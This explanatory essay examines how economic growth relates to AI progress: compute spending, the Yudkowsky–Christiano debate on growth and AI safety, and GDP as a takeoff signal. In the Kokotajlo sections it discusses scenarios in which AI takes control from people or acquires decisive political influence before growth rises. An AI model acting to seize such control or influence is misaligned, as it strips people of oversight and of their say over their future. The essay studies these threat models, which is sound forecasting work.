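A developer whose budget stopped growing would still get more for its money each year. If chips become 30% more cost-effective and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 2.8, the same budget achieves what would have required 3.6 times as much spending a year earlier. Whitfill and colleagues themselves estimate algorithmic progress at a factor of 3.5 a year, but the 95% interval is about 2 to 37. Official chip specifications may also understate the gain. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to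 run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

But algorithms would probably not keep improving at that pace, because finding better ones takes experiments, which need compute. In the model above, if compute grows 37% a year, growth in algorithmic efficiency eventually slows to about 34% a year. If compute stayed constant, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year, for the same reason that a constant number of researchers can't sustain a constant rate of TFP growth.

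### Limits that could bind before the size of the economy

One reply to the ceiling calculation is that companies will run short of revenue, electricity or chips long before AI takes 5% of world output. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies spent $496.7 billion on capex, nearly all of the $498 billion in cash that their operations brought in, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the companies lost a combined $900 billion in market value in one day after their third-quarter results, and that Alphabet and Meta plan to raise money by selling shares. A few more years of 70% growth would need either much higher revenue or a lot of outside money.

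Physical supply is also short. Microsoft cut its guidance for 2026 by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a data centre takes one to two years to build, a very large one with its own power plant two to three, and a new advanced chip factory four to five. Investors want to see returns before they commit to the next step, so longer projects delay later investments. The essay's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, and that a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

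That slowdown hasn't appeared yet. The essay started from a trend in which OpenAI's computing grew by a factor of 2.2 a year, and the company has since committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Construction delays limit how fast the share can rise but don't set a permanent maximum, because companies can build more factories and power stations if they expect customers to pay for them.

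Revenue may prove the more lasting limit, although it too is growing quickly. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic's computing costs fell from 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later. But its annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $46 billion, less than 0.04% of world output. To sustain AI capex of 2% of world output, the industry would eventually have to earn at least that much from its customers, who pay out of their own incomes. The size of the economy would then limit AI budgets by limiting the industry's sales, even if investors were willing to lend more.

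## Judging whether faster or slower growth would speed up or delay AI

A larger economy can pay for more AI research, but whether a change in growth speeds up or delays advanced AI also depends on what caused the change. A banking crisis, a war or an invention can change growth and also move money, people and chips into or out of AI. These direct effects may be much larger than the effect of the change in output, and they may work in the opposite direction.

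### The argument for slower growth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, brought this question to the field when he suggested in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013) that a weak economy might be good news. "FAI" stands for Friendly AI, by which he meant AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way as it improves itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky saw the future as a race between Friendly AI, which would have goals that are good for humanity, and unfriendly AI, which would not. He thought Friendly AI needed a difficult theory in which each insight builds on the one before, while separate teams could develop the pieces of unfriendly AI at the same time. Unfriendly AI would also gain more from raw computing power. Growth helps pay for researchers and computers on both sides, but in his view it would help unfriendly AI more. He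 therefore preferred a world in which unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one in which it was due in 2035. He did not propose deliberately slowing the economy, which he thought risky and unlikely to achieve much, but he asked whether a conscientious person should pass up chances to speed up growth.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, gave a simpler version in the comments. In his example, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI takes 2,000, and people currently do 10 units a year on unfriendly AI and 1 on Friendly AI. In a stagnant economy, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If economic growth raises both kinds of work by 5% a year, he estimated that it arrives after about 35 years, though adding up the work year by year gives closer to 37. That leaves much less time for something to change the balance between the two kinds of work.

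In this example, however, growth does not change how much safety work gets done before the deadline. Safety researchers complete 100 units whether the race lasts 100 years or 37. The total changes only if growth affects safety work more or less strongly than AI work, which is why a commenter called owencb wanted to compare the two elasticities. The table uses Wei Dai's numbers.

| Economy | Growth of AI work | Growth of safety work | Years until unfriendly AI | Safety work done by then |
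|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnant | 0% | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| Growing by 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 37 | 59 |
| Growing by 5% | 5% | 5% | 37 | 100 |
| Growing by 5% | 5% | 7.5% | 37 | 176 |

owencb leaned towards the last row. In a richer society, he argued, a larger proportion of people can afford to do or fund work that brings no quick return, and safety research is closer to that description than AI research is. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of an economic model of growth and extinction risk, rejects many of the model's conclusions but keeps a similar one: people who are better off should want to spend more on protecting their future. That describes what a society would do if it spent optimally, and societies often don't. In a discussion of the same model, *Existential risk and economic growth*, a reader also noticed that extinction risk seemed to be higher with faster growth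 over the first hundred years. For AI, those are the years that matter.

Yudkowsky replied to Wei Dai that the movement behind safety work was growing faster than the economy, which would make the case for slower growth much stronger. Suppose safety work grows by 10% a year independently of the economy. In the stagnant economy, researchers finish all 2,000 units after 56 years, long before unfriendly AI arrives. With 5% economic growth, they have finished only about 320 units when it arrives. owencb called this the strongest argument against growth, but pointed out that the movement's growth probably depends partly on the economy. If stagnation cut that growth from 10% to 2% a year, researchers would finish about 310 units in the century available, and a stagnant economy would no longer have an advantage.

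AI work also grows partly independently of the economy, which weakens the argument. Suppose AI work grows by 50% a year when the economy grows by 5%, and by 43% when it stagnates. Unfriendly AI then arrives after 9.7 years in the growing economy and 10.6 in the stagnant one. Stagnation delays it by less than a year, compared with 63 years in Wei Dai's example. Since AI computing has recently grown several-fold a year, this scenario is closer to the present situation than a race in which both sides grow as fast as GDP.

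### What runs on calendar time

Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that growth favors research that is hard to divide among people, the opposite of what he claimed. If the economy grows without more people in it, each person gets more done in a lifetime, so one researcher can do in sequence what several would otherwise have done in parallel. Robotic cars, for instance, would give a researcher more hours to think.

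Grace's argument holds if growth makes each researcher more productive and the number of researchers stays about the same. It fails if growth mainly pays for more researchers, and AI companies have used their money to hire rapidly. Better roads and software also save a theorist some time without speeding up the hard part of a proof. The argument is a good reason to doubt that general prosperity makes research more parallel, but it is weaker when a lot of money goes into one field.

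Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made a broader objection in the comments on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*. He argued that growth would make no difference if it sped up everything equally, so its effect depends on what it speeds up less or not at all. Growth speeds up most things that people are trying to do, such as educating people, advancing science and improving government. It doesn't speed up ageing or natural disasters, and it speeds up wars and accidents less than it speeds up deliberate work. A faster-growing world should therefore have fewer wars before it reaches any given technology.

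Suppose a major war has a 0.5% chance of breaking out each year, however fast the economy grows. If advanced AI is 50 years away, the chance of a war before it arrives is 22%. If faster growth brings it forward to 37 years away, the chance falls to 17%. Yudkowsky doubted that such effects would decide how AI turns out, and asked for a concrete story in which they did. Christiano suggested that people under less pressure from war or social collapse would be more willing to delay a dangerous system. Yudkowsky answered that faster growth would still leave them less time to think before making that decision.

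They also disagreed about how much confidence a long argument deserves. Christiano broke Yudkowsky's case into five claims:

- The future depends mainly on whether AI is friendly.
- AI is coming fairly soon, and relevant work has begun.
- Friendliness depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals.
- The main difficulty of that theory is that its steps have to follow one another.
- A bit more growth now would noticeably change how parallel the relevant work is.

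He gave each of the five claims at most an even chance, and all five together less than 1%. He roughly estimated that raising economic productivity by 1% would make the future 0.00002% worse through this mechanism, a harm that the benefits of peace alone would outweigh. Yudkowsky replied that splitting any argument into enough steps makes it look improbable. He considered the second claim irrelevant and merged the third and fourth. Multiplying the probabilities he gave for the rest yields between a half and two thirds.

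Events since 2013 support the second claim and weaken the third. AI progressed quickly, but its developers did not build it around a theory of stable goals, and much safety research now consists of experiments that researchers can't do until the models exist. A delay just before AI becomes dangerously capable would therefore help this kind of work more than a delay of the same length ten years earlier, but no one can choose when an economic slump happens.

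### When growth and research part ways

The commenter Kawoomba objected that what matters is technological growth, for which economic growth "can be a proxy". Research is such a small part of the world economy that almost anything can outweigh the effect of growth on it. A cold war between China and the United States, for example, would slow growth but greatly speed up research on technologies with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed that research was small enough for this to happen. Another commenter, Dr_Manhattan, noted that even the investor Peter Thiel, who believed technology had stagnated, made an exception for computers. An economy could therefore grow slowly for decades without slowing AI much.

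A third, roystgnr, concluded that the question has no definite answer until someone specifies what made growth faster or slower, because growth sums up nearly everything people do and nobody can change it while holding all else equal. Economists have studied two causes in some detail: slumps and large government research programmes.

### Research during recessions

Many economists expected firms to do more research in a recession, because a firm loses little by moving people from production to developing new products when sales are weak. About 40% of the wages American companies pay for research go to support staff, many of whom could do other work. Firms do seem to retrain workers and reorganise more in slack periods.

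Research by private industry has tended to weaken during American recessions. In *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?*, Barlevy (2005) compared recessions from 1954 to 2002 with inflation-adjusted research spending by private industry and the number of scientists and engineers it employed. The headcount is a useful check because it does not depend on a price index. At least one of the two measures weakened in almost every recession year; the early 1980s were the exception. *On the Cyclicality of R&D* (2007) found the same tendency across 20 manufacturing industries from 1958 to 1998.

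After 1980, declines in research matched recessions less closely. Barlevy (2004) reports in *On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models* that research spending began to fall only after the 1991 recession had ended. Spending fell sharply in the 2001 recession, but growth in research employment had already been weakening for several years. A recession is therefore a rough guide to when research will slow.

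Lack of credit does not seem to fully explain why research growth falls in recessions, even though research costs money now and pays off later. Barlevy looked at listed companies with at least $50 million in cash or a net worth of at least $150 million, in 1996 dollars. These companies should have held their research steady or increased it if credit were the whole problem, but the growth of their research spending fell in every recession and followed GDP more closely than it did at listed companies as a whole. Large companies matter most for the total, because firms with at least 5,000 employees did 81% of the research that American industry paid for and carried out between 1957 and 1998.

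Barlevy's own explanation is that rivals learn from an innovation and eventually take its profits. The innovator earns most in the first few years, so innovating is more profitable when customers are spending freely, even though research disrupts production most then. In *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development*, Barlevy (2007) accepts that some of this pattern may be desirable but argues that companies carry it too far. Some independent evidence supports the explanation. Sedgley, Burger and Tan cite a finding by Kira Fabrizio and Ulya Tsolmon that research follows the business cycle more closely in industries where products go out of date quickly and patents protect them poorly.

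A leading AI model may keep its lead for only a few months, and competitors copy its methods, so its developer has to profit from it early. By Barlevy's reasoning, AI developers should therefore cut back sharply if they expect their customers to have less money in the next year or two. They may not cut back if they are competing for a market they expect to be far larger later, because early profits then matter less to the decision.

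A decade of slow growth may matter more for AI than a short recession. Diego Comin and Mark Gertler, whose work Barlevy cites, found that research also moves with output over cycles of 8 to 50 years. But the longer the period, the harder it is to tell whether research or output is the cause. A shortage of inventions might cause twenty years of weak growth, but it could hardly cause a year-long slump in the same year.

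### Invention in the Great Depression

The Depression is the most severe test available, yet American TFP grew quickly during that decade. Nanda and Nicholas (2014), in *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, found that companies exposed to failing banks produced fewer and less important inventions. The damage was greatest at companies that did research in industries that needed a lot of capital. But the national effect was limited because many research-intensive companies were in counties with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital.

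Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, used a century of American patents to compare places the crisis hit hard with places it hit less. In the harder-hit areas, patents by independent inventors fell sharply and stayed low, mostly because the inventors could no longer get finance. The fall was largest among young inventors and weaker patents, while large firms patented more. *Crisis Innovation*, an earlier version of the study, found no visible change in how often later patents cited work from the affected areas, although inventors there filed fewer patents. Some inventors joined companies, which in the long run produced more influential patents.

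Comparing places does not capture any decline in invention that the Depression caused everywhere, for instance because customers all over the country had less to spend. But it does show that a financial crisis can change who invents much more than it changes the amount of important invention.

Big technology companies resemble the large firms of the 1930s because, until recently, they could pay for most of their AI spending with their own cash. Developers that rely on outside investors, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are more like the independent inventors. A crisis might therefore move researchers from these developers to the big technology companies, and slow the field less than one would expect from the failure of a well-known developer.

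### AI research after 2008 and in 2020

The two most recent global slumps did not obviously interrupt AI research. American companies cut their research spending by about 3% in 2009, according to National Science Foundation figures. Three years later, a University of Toronto team won an image recognition contest with a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. The result set off the present wave of investment in AI. Because the work needed only two graphics cards, it did not depend on a booming economy, although it did rely on the many gamers whose purchases had paid for the cards' development.

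In 2020 world output fell by about 3%, but American companies raised their research spending by about 9%. OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 that May, and in November Google's DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold system could accurately predict the shapes of many proteins. Both labs already had secure funding when the pandemic began, since Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and Google owned DeepMind. Lockdowns also pushed customers towards online services, which enriched the companies that pay for much AI research. A slump that began with a collapse in technology shares would have had a very different effect on AI research, even with the same fall in output.

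Nobody knows how much faster AI would have advanced without either slump, and two cases are too few to establish a rule. They are also a poor guide to the next slump. A university could afford AI research in 2012, and in 2020 it was still a small expense for a large company. In 2026 it depends on hundreds of billions of dollars a year of investment in chips and buildings, which companies can postpone when money runs short.

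### Research directed by the state

Kawoomba's example of a cold war depends on governments being able to speed up the research they want, whatever the economy is doing. During the Second World War, the American Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities for work on radar, medicine and other military needs. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat compared fields of technology in different parts of the country by how much of this funding they had received. Those that received more went on to produce more patents, and the difference lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted towards the subjects the office had supported.

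In *Moonshot*, Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley studied how research spending during the space race affected local growth. Research contracts often go to places that are growing anyway, so a simple comparison would overstate their effect. Kantor and Whalley instead used declassified intelligence reports to identify the technologies in the Soviet space programme, then found American counties where inventors had worked on similar technologies before the race began. These counties had the skills NASA suddenly needed, for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects. Space-related manufacturing grew faster there, with more jobs and capital. But the gains were about as large as one would expect from other government spending, so they are weak evidence that space research made the wider economy more inventive.

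The effect of research on general productivity seems to depend on its purpose. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) uses the history of postwar budget decisions for five large federal agencies to identify changes in research funding that were not responses to the economy. Increases in non-defence funding raised the TFP of American business, but only after many years, while increases in defence funding had no clear effect. Defence research may still have achieved its aims, since a better missile can do exactly what its buyers wanted without making any business more productive. A military AI programme could likewise make rapid progress for years without raising TFP.

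This evidence supports only half of Kawoomba's example, because the American economy grew rapidly during the war and again in the 1960s, so neither programme ran in a weak economy. The government also took many scientists away from other work, so the total gain in research was smaller than the gain in the favoured fields. Private companies already spend heavily on AI, and a government that wanted to speed it up today would be adding to that spending. If chips or electricity are scarce, extra money would achieve little unless the government also used its powers to build power stations faster or to take chips from other users.

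### Estimating the effect of a change in growth

A growth forecast alone is therefore not enough to predict whether AI progress will speed up or slow down. A forecaster also has to identify what is expected to change growth, then work out whether that cause moves money, talent or chips towards AI or away from it, and then estimate the size of the effect. The table works through the second step for some common causes.

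| Cause | Growth | Money, talent and chips for AI | Likely effect on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors lose confidence in AI | Slightly slower | Much less money, fewer orders for chips | Delay |
| A banking crisis unrelated to technology | Much slower | Outside finance dries up, some researchers move to richer companies | Some delay, uneven between developers |
| A cold war | Slower | More public money, but fewer chips for countries cut off from suppliers | Could go either way, and may differ by country |
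| A large oil discovery | Faster | Little change | Almost none |
| AI makes businesses more productive | Faster | More revenue for AI developers | Faster progress |

In the last row, AI causes the growth, so the fact that the two rise together doesn't show that a policy that raised growth by other means would speed up AI.

The number depends on how strongly AI spending responds to output and how quickly it is growing anyway. As an approximation,

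delay in years = ε × ln(expected output / actual output) / ln(yearly growth factor of AI spending)

where ε is the elasticity of AI spending with respect to output. Suppose world output grows by 2.5% a year instead of 5% for five years, which leaves it 11% smaller than expected. If ε is 1 and AI spending is growing by 70% a year, spending falls less than three months behind. If ε is 3, because investors and customers cut AI first, the delay is about eight months. Once AI spending grows by only 20% a year, the same slowdown costs eight months with ε at 1 and two years with ε at 3. Growth therefore matters more for AI that is decades away than for AI expected within a few years.

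A direct shock to AI spending can easily have a larger effect. If investors got scared and AI spending fell by 30% for one year instead of rising by 70%, then resumed its old growth rate, it would be about 20 months behind its previous path. AI infrastructure built in the United States amounts to about 0.8% of American GDP, so such a cut would directly reduce GDP by only about a quarter of a percent, which someone who followed only GDP might not notice.

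These are delays in spending, and the delay in AI itself could be shorter or longer, depending on how quickly algorithms improve in the meantime. Yudkowsky's question also requires a separate estimate for safety work, which can have different funders. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, AI safety lost one of its largest donors within days. The collapse barely affected GDP, and AI developers kept expanding.

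## Judging whether growth would give warning of transformative AI

If AI is about to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, economic growth might rise first and give people time to prepare. Some forecasters rely on this signal enough to define their terms by growth. Others expect growth to look normal until it is too late to act.

### Definitions based on growth

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. World growth would rise from about 3% a year to 30%, and output would double every 2.6 years. Because she assumes adoption, software can qualify before anyone has installed it, while growth is still about 3%.

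Paul Christiano uses growth to describe AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had sorted takeoffs by length, from minutes or days (fast) to decades or centuries (slow), but AI Impacts, a research group, points out that it was usually unclear what would count as a takeoff. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth would average 19% a year for four years before it reached 100%, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world has seen.

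Christiano expects a slow takeoff because developers try to make each system as useful as they can. If a company can raise money for an AI that would overwhelm its rivals, someone could have profited from a weaker one six months earlier at half the cost. Yudkowsky replied that a small change in design can make a huge difference to impact. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but they have had less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers do select AI for it. That is a good reason to expect useful AI to come before overwhelming AI, but it doesn't show that useful AI will come years earlier or spread quickly enough to double world output.

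Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* restates Christiano's definition as the ratio between one doubling time and the next. This ratio determines how much warning people get. Suppose world output has just doubled in eight years, which already means growth of 9% a year. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, six years remain before the start of a doubling that takes only one year. If each takes a quarter as long, two years remain, and the next doubling then takes six months. If each takes an eighth as long, the one-year doubling starts immediately.

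Between 1500 and 1913, the doubling time of world output shrank by a factor of two to three from one doubling to the next, and since then it has shrunk by a factor of less than two. Davidson's best guess was that AI would bring a couple of doublings in which the time shrank by a factor of three or four, but he gave more than a 20% chance to a factor above eight. He also uses a simpler measure, the time that world growth takes to rise from 5% a year to 20%. Growth has not averaged more than 5% over any five years since the 1970s, so sustained growth above that rate would stand out. A single year is less reliable, because growth can jump after a recession. World output grew by about 6% in 2021 as countries recovered from the pandemic, and Davidson's measure excludes such rebounds.

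### How steady progress in AI can make growth jump

Growth may give little notice even if AI advances smoothly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains why by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. The table adds numbers to this division: the AI part starts at 0.1% of world output and either doubles or quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year.

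| Year | World growth if the AI part doubles each year | World growth if it quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 3.7% | 19% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 58% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 142% |

In the last column, world growth goes from 4% to 58% in three years, although the AI part grows at the same rate throughout. The first one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling has finished, so this steady progress would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's definition. If the AI part only doubles each year, growth first exceeds 5% in year 6 and 20% in year 10, which gives four years' notice instead of two. The calculation values both parts at constant prices. If AI output became very cheap and its weight in real GDP fell, growth would rise later and by less.

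### Kokotajlo's case against using growth

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that the date to worry about is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He could think of nothing except AI that was likely to make world growth take off within twenty years. Faster growth would therefore be an effect of AI capabilities and would follow them after a delay. Loss of control would be an effect of AI capabilities too, but perhaps of different ones, and after a different delay. Growth gives warning only if

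date of AI that can raise growth + delay until growth rises < date of AI that can cost people control + delay until they lose it

Suppose AI that could transform the economy arrives in 2030 but takes six years to spread, while AI that could take control from people arrives in 2033 and does so in 2034. Growth would rise in 2036, two years after people lost control, even though the useful AI came three years before the dangerous AI. If the useful AI spread in two years instead of six, growth would rise in 2032 and give two years' warning.

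Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect the delay before growth speeds up to be the longer one. Before AI can speed up the world economy, companies have to design new products, build factories and displace established competitors, and AI has to become cheaper than the workers it replaces. New capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. A system that costs a million dollars a day is too expensive for ordinary office work, but it might still give decisive political influence to whoever controls it, or acquire such influence itself. Rival governments might keep their best AI off the market. AI tools for persuasion might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on safeguards.

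He claims only that nobody has shown the two dates to be close together, not that control will certainly be lost first. A forecaster who sees growth of 3% therefore can't conclude that dangerous AI is years away. Growth still has some use as a warning sign, because a sustained rise to 8% or 10% with no other obvious cause would be strong evidence that AI was transforming the economy.

Kokotajlo points to the European empires as a historical parallel. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. In the data he used, world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not pick up much until around 1850. In his view, non-Europeans had passed a point of no return before any acceleration was visible.

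He also describes two scenarios in which economic growth doesn't reflect the speed of takeoff. He would judge a takeoff's speed by how much warning and preparation it allows, including whether smaller failures come first, whether many developers have advanced AI, and whether people are worried in time. In the first scenario, AI improves gradually and everyone can see it coming, but businesses take years to put it to use. By then much better AI exists, and world growth jumps from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%. In the second, a government and a company pool their computing power and reach human-level AI suddenly. It costs $10,000 an hour to run, so it hardly affects the economy at first. Growth then rises slowly enough to meet Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, but only after people have lost control.

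### Replies to Kokotajlo

Matthew Barnett, who studies AI and economic growth, cites a textbook in which Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt write that major new technologies may reduce output at first. Growth could then fall slightly just as AI was becoming powerful, as in the productivity J-curve.

Christiano objected to the parallel with the empires. World figures for the period are unreliable, so he looked at individual countries and used population, which moves closely with output in a farming economy. Britain's population had already been growing unusually quickly for centuries, at a rate he put at 0.14% a year, or a doubling every 500 years. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, but common estimates are closer to 50-fold. Someone watching the leading country rather than the world would have had a much earlier signal.

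Kokotajlo accepted that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better guide than world output, and that the parallel supported his argument less than he had thought. But he still thought conquest was well under way before anyone could have been sure that growth had changed. The same problem would affect AI. If American output doubled in 15 years and then again in seven, many economists could explain the first years of the faster doubling as a recovery or a few good years.

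In a later conversation, Christiano argued that companies would develop products with AI much faster than they did with earlier technologies, so economic growth could speed up in the months or years before a much better system replaced the current one. Kokotajlo was not persuaded. Software companies can update a product for all their customers in a day, but a factory may still need new machines to use it.

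Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep AI's effect on growth small. He argued that a vaccine may take a day to design, but most of the time before anyone receives it is spent on approval, and that governments that prevent people from building houses will also prevent AI from building them. He therefore expects GDP to stay on trend until an AI is powerful enough to get around such barriers. Because this could happen, *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* concludes that forecasters need other measures, and asks which ones would have shown computers replacing typists.

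Yudkowsky's argument is convincing for housing and medicine, but much less so for software, advertising or design, where a company can usually adopt AI without permission. Regulation also varies by country. If strict rules were the main obstacle, growth should rise first in countries with looser rules, which is another reason to watch individual countries.

### Whether AI automates its own research first

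Much of the disagreement is about which work AI will take over first. If it starts with ordinary work across the economy, employers, workers and statisticians will notice long before AI can do everything. If it starts with AI research, a few laboratories could build much stronger systems while the rest of the economy looked the same.

Ege Erdil and Barnett expect AI to automate ordinary work before research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they estimate that private and public research together added about 0.4 percentage points a year to American TFP between 1988 and 2022, or about a fifth of the roughly 1.9% annual growth in labour productivity. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so most of the money to be made from AI is outside research.

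Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. Of 14 tasks in the official description of a medical scientist's job, they judged that an AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone, and only one of the five most important. The other tasks require handling samples, using equipment or directing other people. By the time AI can do all of that, it should be able to do most other jobs. They therefore expect waves of job losses that everyone can see before AI has transformative effects.

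The example of the medical scientist is weak evidence about AI research, because AI researchers handle no tissue samples and do most of their experiments on computers. AI also does not have to be adopted in its largest market first, because a laboratory can use a new model in its own research the day it finishes training, without finding customers or redesigning anyone else's business.

Erdil and Barnett's argument about computing power applies more directly. AI research needs experiments, which need chips, so computing power could be a weak link. They cite an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value, and with research effort making up half the value of the inputs, the weak-link formula implies that unlimited effort on a fixed stock of chips would make research at most about five times as fast. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that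 nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research itself.

### Whether the research loop would sustain itself

Tom Cunningham and eight other economists study this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a technology that helps to improve itself, as almost every technology does, to an explosion of intelligence. Two of the economists write for METR (2026) that these different uses have caused a lot of confusion. The paper instead defines a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI makes AI progress speed up even without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.

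Full automation of AI research doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate without outside help, although some authors have treated it as sufficient. Suppose AI does all the research on algorithms, using a fixed number of chips, and that doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers. The first doubling takes a year. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, twice as many researchers finish the second in nine months and the third takes less than seven, so progress accelerates. If each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though no human is involved.

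Which case applies depends on how quickly AI research gets harder, so Cunningham and colleagues state their conditions in terms of elasticities that researchers could measure. Epoch AI's earlier work on several kinds of software suggested that, if research effort were the only input, a self-sustaining acceleration was about as likely as not. A shortage of computing power would make it less likely.

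More money for chips could relieve that shortage. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops together, one in which progress in one field of research helps other fields and one in which higher output pays for more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. If that is right, an observer who waited for automation to spread through the economy would see very little of it before growth exploded. However, the simulation is simple, and bottlenecks would prevent the explosion unless automation of further tasks advanced quickly enough.

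Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more sceptical. It argues that models become central to developing their successors, but each additional agent or chip produces more repeated and wasted work, so progress looks closer to linear than explosive.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. In September, the company reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

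These figures show rapid change, but they come from companies that benefit from impressive results. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading the work, and people still supervised that work. At OpenAI, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. The share of code is even weaker evidence, since programmers can produce far more code without finishing much more software.

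*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) independently tested agents on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents would succeed, but they suggest that the agents were better at running experiments than at judging what the results meant.

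Outside reactions to Anthropic's claims were mixed. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Barnett, who again pointed to shortages of data and computing power, and the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who thought the claims reflected some marketing and a lot of sincere belief. Better evidence of a self-sustaining loop would be capabilities improving faster while computing and staff grew no faster than before. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose at a fairly steady rate from late 2024 to September 2026, so automated research had not visibly changed the trend. An effect could still appear later, because a better training method takes months to reach a released model.

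### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

People can disagree about growth even when they all assume very capable AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts, asked economists to suppose that AI makes very rapid progress by 2030. Their typical forecast for American growth by mid-century was still about 3% to 4% a year. Trammell's guesses for an economy in which machines can do everything imply a median peak growth rate about ten times today's. The two forecasts differ by a factor of almost ten, though they start from different assumptions.

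If the surveyed economists are right, growth would not give a clear warning at any stage. A rise of one or two percentage points spread over decades looks much like an ordinary boom, and world growth would not reach Davidson's 5% threshold unless other countries accelerated far more. Weak links would explain such a forecast. In Davidson's model, for example, even unlimited thinking by AI raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay the same.

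Someone who thinks rapid progress is unlikely may never have worked out what it would involve, and may make a conditional forecast by just adjusting an ordinary one upwards. So the survey is better evidence of what economists believe than of what would happen if progress were rapid.

### Which indicators should move first

If AI spreads through ordinary work, AI companies' revenue should rise well before GDP does. In 2023 Christiano proposed using that revenue as a test. He expected AI to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth explodes. He represented the opposing view as a range for that figure from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. Anthropic's revenue alone, about $46 billion a year, is already 61% of the way through that range on a logarithmic scale. By this reasoning, the odds should have shifted towards a slow takeoff by a factor of about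 2.6.

Another researcher objected that believers in a fast takeoff had never made that prediction. Translation alone is an industry worth some $60 billion a year, and anyone could have foreseen that ordinary software would take part of it. The objection is fair for the first few billion dollars of AI revenue, but it becomes harder to sustain as revenue approaches trillions, because AI would then be doing a large share of the world's work without having taken off.

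The table compares what each view predicts.

| View | Moves first | Moves next | World growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI spreads through ordinary work first | AI revenue, and employment in the jobs AI can do | TFP in industries that adopted AI early, then GDP in leading countries | Rises years before the most powerful AI |
| AI automates its own research first | Share of research that AI completes without human help | Capabilities gained per unit of compute, and the gap between internal and public models | Stays near 3% until very late |
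| Weak links and friction hold AI back | Output of code and other automated tasks | Spending on the work that people still have to do | Drifts up by a point or two, if at all |

Anyone can follow revenue and employment, but the early signs of automated research appear inside a few companies. Researchers there would know first if an unreleased model was far ahead of the public ones, or if projects that used to need twenty people now needed two. Under the second view, the public gets a warning only if the companies regularly publish figures on these changes, define them the same way each time, and let outsiders check them.

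## A worked case: what United States growth in 2023–2026 says about AI

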